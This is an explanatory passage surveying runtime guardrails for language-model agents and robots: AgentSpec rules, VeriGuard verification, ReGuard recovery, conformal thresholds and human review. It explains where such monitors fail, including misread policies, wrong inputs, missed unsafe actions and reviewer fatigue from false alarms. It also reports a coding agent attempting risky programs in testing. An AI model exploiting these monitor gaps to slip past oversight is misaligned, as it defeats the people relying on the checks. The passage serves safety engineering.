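Language-model agents can send emails, run programs and move money. Organisations often have written policies for such actions, and several systems turn these policies into rules that a program can check. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name. An AgentSpec rule has three parts: a trigger (the agent is about to make a transfer), a condition (the recipient is not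 a verified family member) and a response (ask the user). Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

The conditions are short programs. One checks whether a web address is missing from a list of trusted sites. Another checks whether a robot is about to pour water onto something that isn't on a list of things allowed to get wet, such as houseplants.

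Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. Their rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58, about one in six, because they would have done no harm. Of the 89 programs the rules didn't flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent hadn't produced the requested flaw. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%.

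In tests with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. They also reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Simulated cars obeyed the rules in all eight traffic scenarios.

Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the coding results show how well rules work when designers already know the dangers. When OpenAI's language model o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. The result for the household robot is unclear because the paper's table and abstract disagree. In the table, 95.56% is the share of risky scenarios in which the rules intervened, but in the abstract it is the precision, the share of interventions that were correct, and the share of risks caught is only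 70.96%.

A user can review these generated rules before they take effect. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal check. Suppose a hospital's policy is that nurses may open the records only of patients in their care. A language model writes a function that permits or denies each request, and a list of conditions the function must meet, such as "if the user is a nurse and the patient is not in her care, deny". The model also lists ambiguities, such as whether a patient who moved to another ward this morning still counts as in the nurse's care. The user resolves them, or the system picks the most plausible reading if no user is available.

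The system then tests the function and passes it to a program verifier, which tries to prove that

{conditions on the input} function {conditions on the output}.

A successful proof means that whenever the input meets the first set of conditions, the result meets the second. If the proof fails, the language model uses the verifier's error message to revise its work.

Two steps remain unverified. A language model wrote both the function and the conditions, so if it misread the policy the same way both times, the proof would still succeed. A language model also supplies the function's inputs while the agent runs. If a nurse asks about "Mrs Lee's potassium" and the model wrongly records Mrs Lee as being in the nurse's care, the function will permit a request that should be denied, even though its logic is correct. Similarly, the car in the earlier example hit the wall because its sensor overstated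 the distance.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) relies on a language model at the same point. The model uses tools to decide whether each condition in a rule is true, and the system stores successful checks as examples for later ones. This makes checking more efficient, but an unnoticed mistake could also be stored as an example.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Most of these systems respond to a violation by blocking something, which can be dangerous when the agent is already in trouble, such as when it is steering a car towards an obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore trained a guardrail called ReGuard that chooses a safer action instead. It estimates the same kind of value as the latent safety filter, but from text descriptions rather than images.

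In one test, a shopping agent must get a cart below $50 before checkout but has time to remove only five items. Removing a cheap item does no immediate harm, but it may leave too few removals for the expensive ones. The guardrail learned to plan for this and succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small language model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, and eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

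In the driving test, which was larger, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A guardrail with full access to the simulator failed in 13%, and GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting failed in 59%.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because a stopped simulation can't crash. The car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor looked only one action ahead and switched too late. A monitor and its fallback therefore have to match, as they do in Simplex.

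ReGuard's monitor identified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. A verified monitor would have to catch all of them. ReGuard also needs a specification. The researchers defined failure exactly, as a distance to an obstacle or as the budget minus the cart's total, and the guardrail learned to predict those failures from text. Training a guardrail to prevent distress would require a simulator that could detect when a patient was distressed, and Pandya and colleagues say that many areas still lack reliable simulators.

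### Calibrating on past cases

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose engineers have recorded how long a spacecraft's controller took to recover from each of 19 faults, and the slowest three recoveries took 40, 46 and 70 seconds. If the next fault is like the others, its recovery time is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the times are ranked from shortest to longest. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the first 18, which would make it no longer than the 18th recorded time, 46 seconds. The engineers can set a deadline of 46 seconds and expect the controller to meet it 90% of the time.

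In general, with n past cases and an acceptable error rate α, the deadline is the time in position

(n + 1)(1 − α),

rounded up. For an error rate of 5%, this is the 19th time, 70 seconds. For 1%, it would be the 20th, which doesn't exist, so the engineers would need at least 99 recorded faults. The method requires no assumption about how recovery times are distributed, but an error rate of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 cases. That makes it a poor tool for ruling out the gravest wrongs, which are hopefully too rare to provide so many examples.

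Shojaei uses a deadline like this for a controller that adapts to faults. When an actuator starts pushing the wrong way, the controller has to work out what has changed before it can correct the spacecraft's motion. Within the range of faults it trained on, it recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of changes in actuator strength. But a latched shield, which puts the spacecraft into a safe mode and then keeps control, can take over before the controller has adapted. Shojaei's *recovery-deadline certificate* addresses this by combining a calibrated deadline with a shield that accounts for the controller's adaptation. In simulation, the controller remained autonomous 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught the cases in which the controller didn't recover.

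The calibrated deadline is a prediction of how long the controller needs to recover, so engineers still have to work out how long the spacecraft can safely wait. If a fault would drain the battery beyond recovery in 30 seconds, the shield has to act by then, even though nine in ten recoveries finish within 46 seconds.

The 90% also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. Shojaei's controller recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside its training range. Adding four times as much data from inside the range made recovery worse, so the variety of the cases mattered more than their number.

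Even when the cases match, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the care robot's designers calibrate a distress monitor to detect 90% of the distress that nurses labelled in recordings. If one recording in ten shows a patient who can't speak, the monitor could miss distress in all of those patients and still meet its target. The designers can calibrate separately for each group, but then they need to know which groups matter and have enough recordings of each.

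Using the threshold can also change the cases the system encounters. Engineers sometimes use conformal prediction to bound a learned model's error, then build the bound into a safety filter. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't preserve the safety guarantee. For example, the filter can send the robot to places it rarely visited during data collection, where the model's errors may be larger. To address this, they update the controller iteratively.

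An alternative is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. For a target error rate of 10%, a program could make the monitor nine units stricter after every miss and one unit looser after every success. These adjustments cancel out when one case in ten is a miss, so over a long period the error rate approaches 10% even if conditions change. But the misses may come close together, and each one counts the same whether the patient was briefly annoyed or terrified. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) addresses the second problem by taking the severity of each miss into account. The program also needs feedback about each miss, which it doesn't get when a patient hides her distress.

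### Asking a person

Some decisions can be left to a person. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact characteristics are uncertain. Safety violations can arise unexpectedly, so the pilots need advance warning based on a clear criterion. The pilot still has to respond to the warning, which the unconscious F-16 student could not do.

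Even an alert person may not follow good advice. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, ReGuard advised a driver played by a language model. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to put it into words. The failure rate fell from 55% to 25% for an ordinary driver, and from 68% to 57% for one who listened only to advice that sounded urgent. Real drivers would behave differently, but the result shows that a correct recommendation isn't enough to prevent failures.

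Asking also takes time, and the system has to be safe while it waits. If a nurse takes 20 seconds to answer, a care robot approaching a patient at 1 metre per second would travel 20 metres in that time. It therefore has to stop before it asks, although a 20-second wait may be a mistake if the patient is bleeding. Designers also have to choose what the robot does if nobody answers.

How much human attention a monitor requires depends mostly on how many false alarms it raises. In the coding test, one in six flagged programs was harmless, but the agent had received only risky instructions. In ordinary use, harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the others. A person then receives 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones. Checking them all at a minute each takes about three and a half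 hours. After approving 20 harmless actions in a row, the person may well approve the next one without reading it.

A more selective monitor would reduce the workload but miss more harm. Designers can also reserve the questions for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money to a stranger, and let the agent proceed with the rest. That requires someone to classify the actions correctly in advance.

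### What remains when the judge is wrong?

| Method | What can be wrong | What verified protection remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent safety filter | The labels, the world model or the estimate of V | None |
| AgentSpec | The rule or one of its conditions | None, although the fixed responses are simple enough to test |
| VeriGuard | The reading of the policy, or the inputs | The function still meets its written conditions for the inputs it receives |
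| ReGuard | The predicted outcome or the recovery action | None |
| Shojaei's recovery deadline | The calibration | The shield's nine rules |
| Asking a person | The person's judgement or attention | Whatever monitor keeps running underneath |

The protection in Shojaei's design comes from a shield with its own formal rules, not from conformal prediction. The designers could have placed that shield under any of the other methods.

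A verified fallback is less useful if its trigger is unverified. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes robots working at the limits of their performance, with an unverified controller and a certified recovery mode. The guarantee holds as long as the robot can still make a certified switch to the recovery mode, so engineers need an accurate model only of that mode. They also need a test for when the switch is about to become impossible, which the framework calculates from a formula. If a learned distress detector triggered the switch instead, there would be no guarantee that it happened in time.

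The safest arrangement for the care robot is to let the learned distress monitor add interventions but never cancel them. The robot would carry out an action only if the distress monitor accepts it and a verified monitor confirms that it can't knock the patient over. The distress monitor's recovery actions would also have to pass the verified monitor's check, because a learned fallback might back the robot away from one patient and into another. A mistake by the distress monitor could then upset the patient or waste her time, but it couldn't cause the robot to knock her over.

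Runtime assurance works for collisions because designers can specify what a collision is. When the harm is in what the robot says, they may have no verified fallback for the learned policy.
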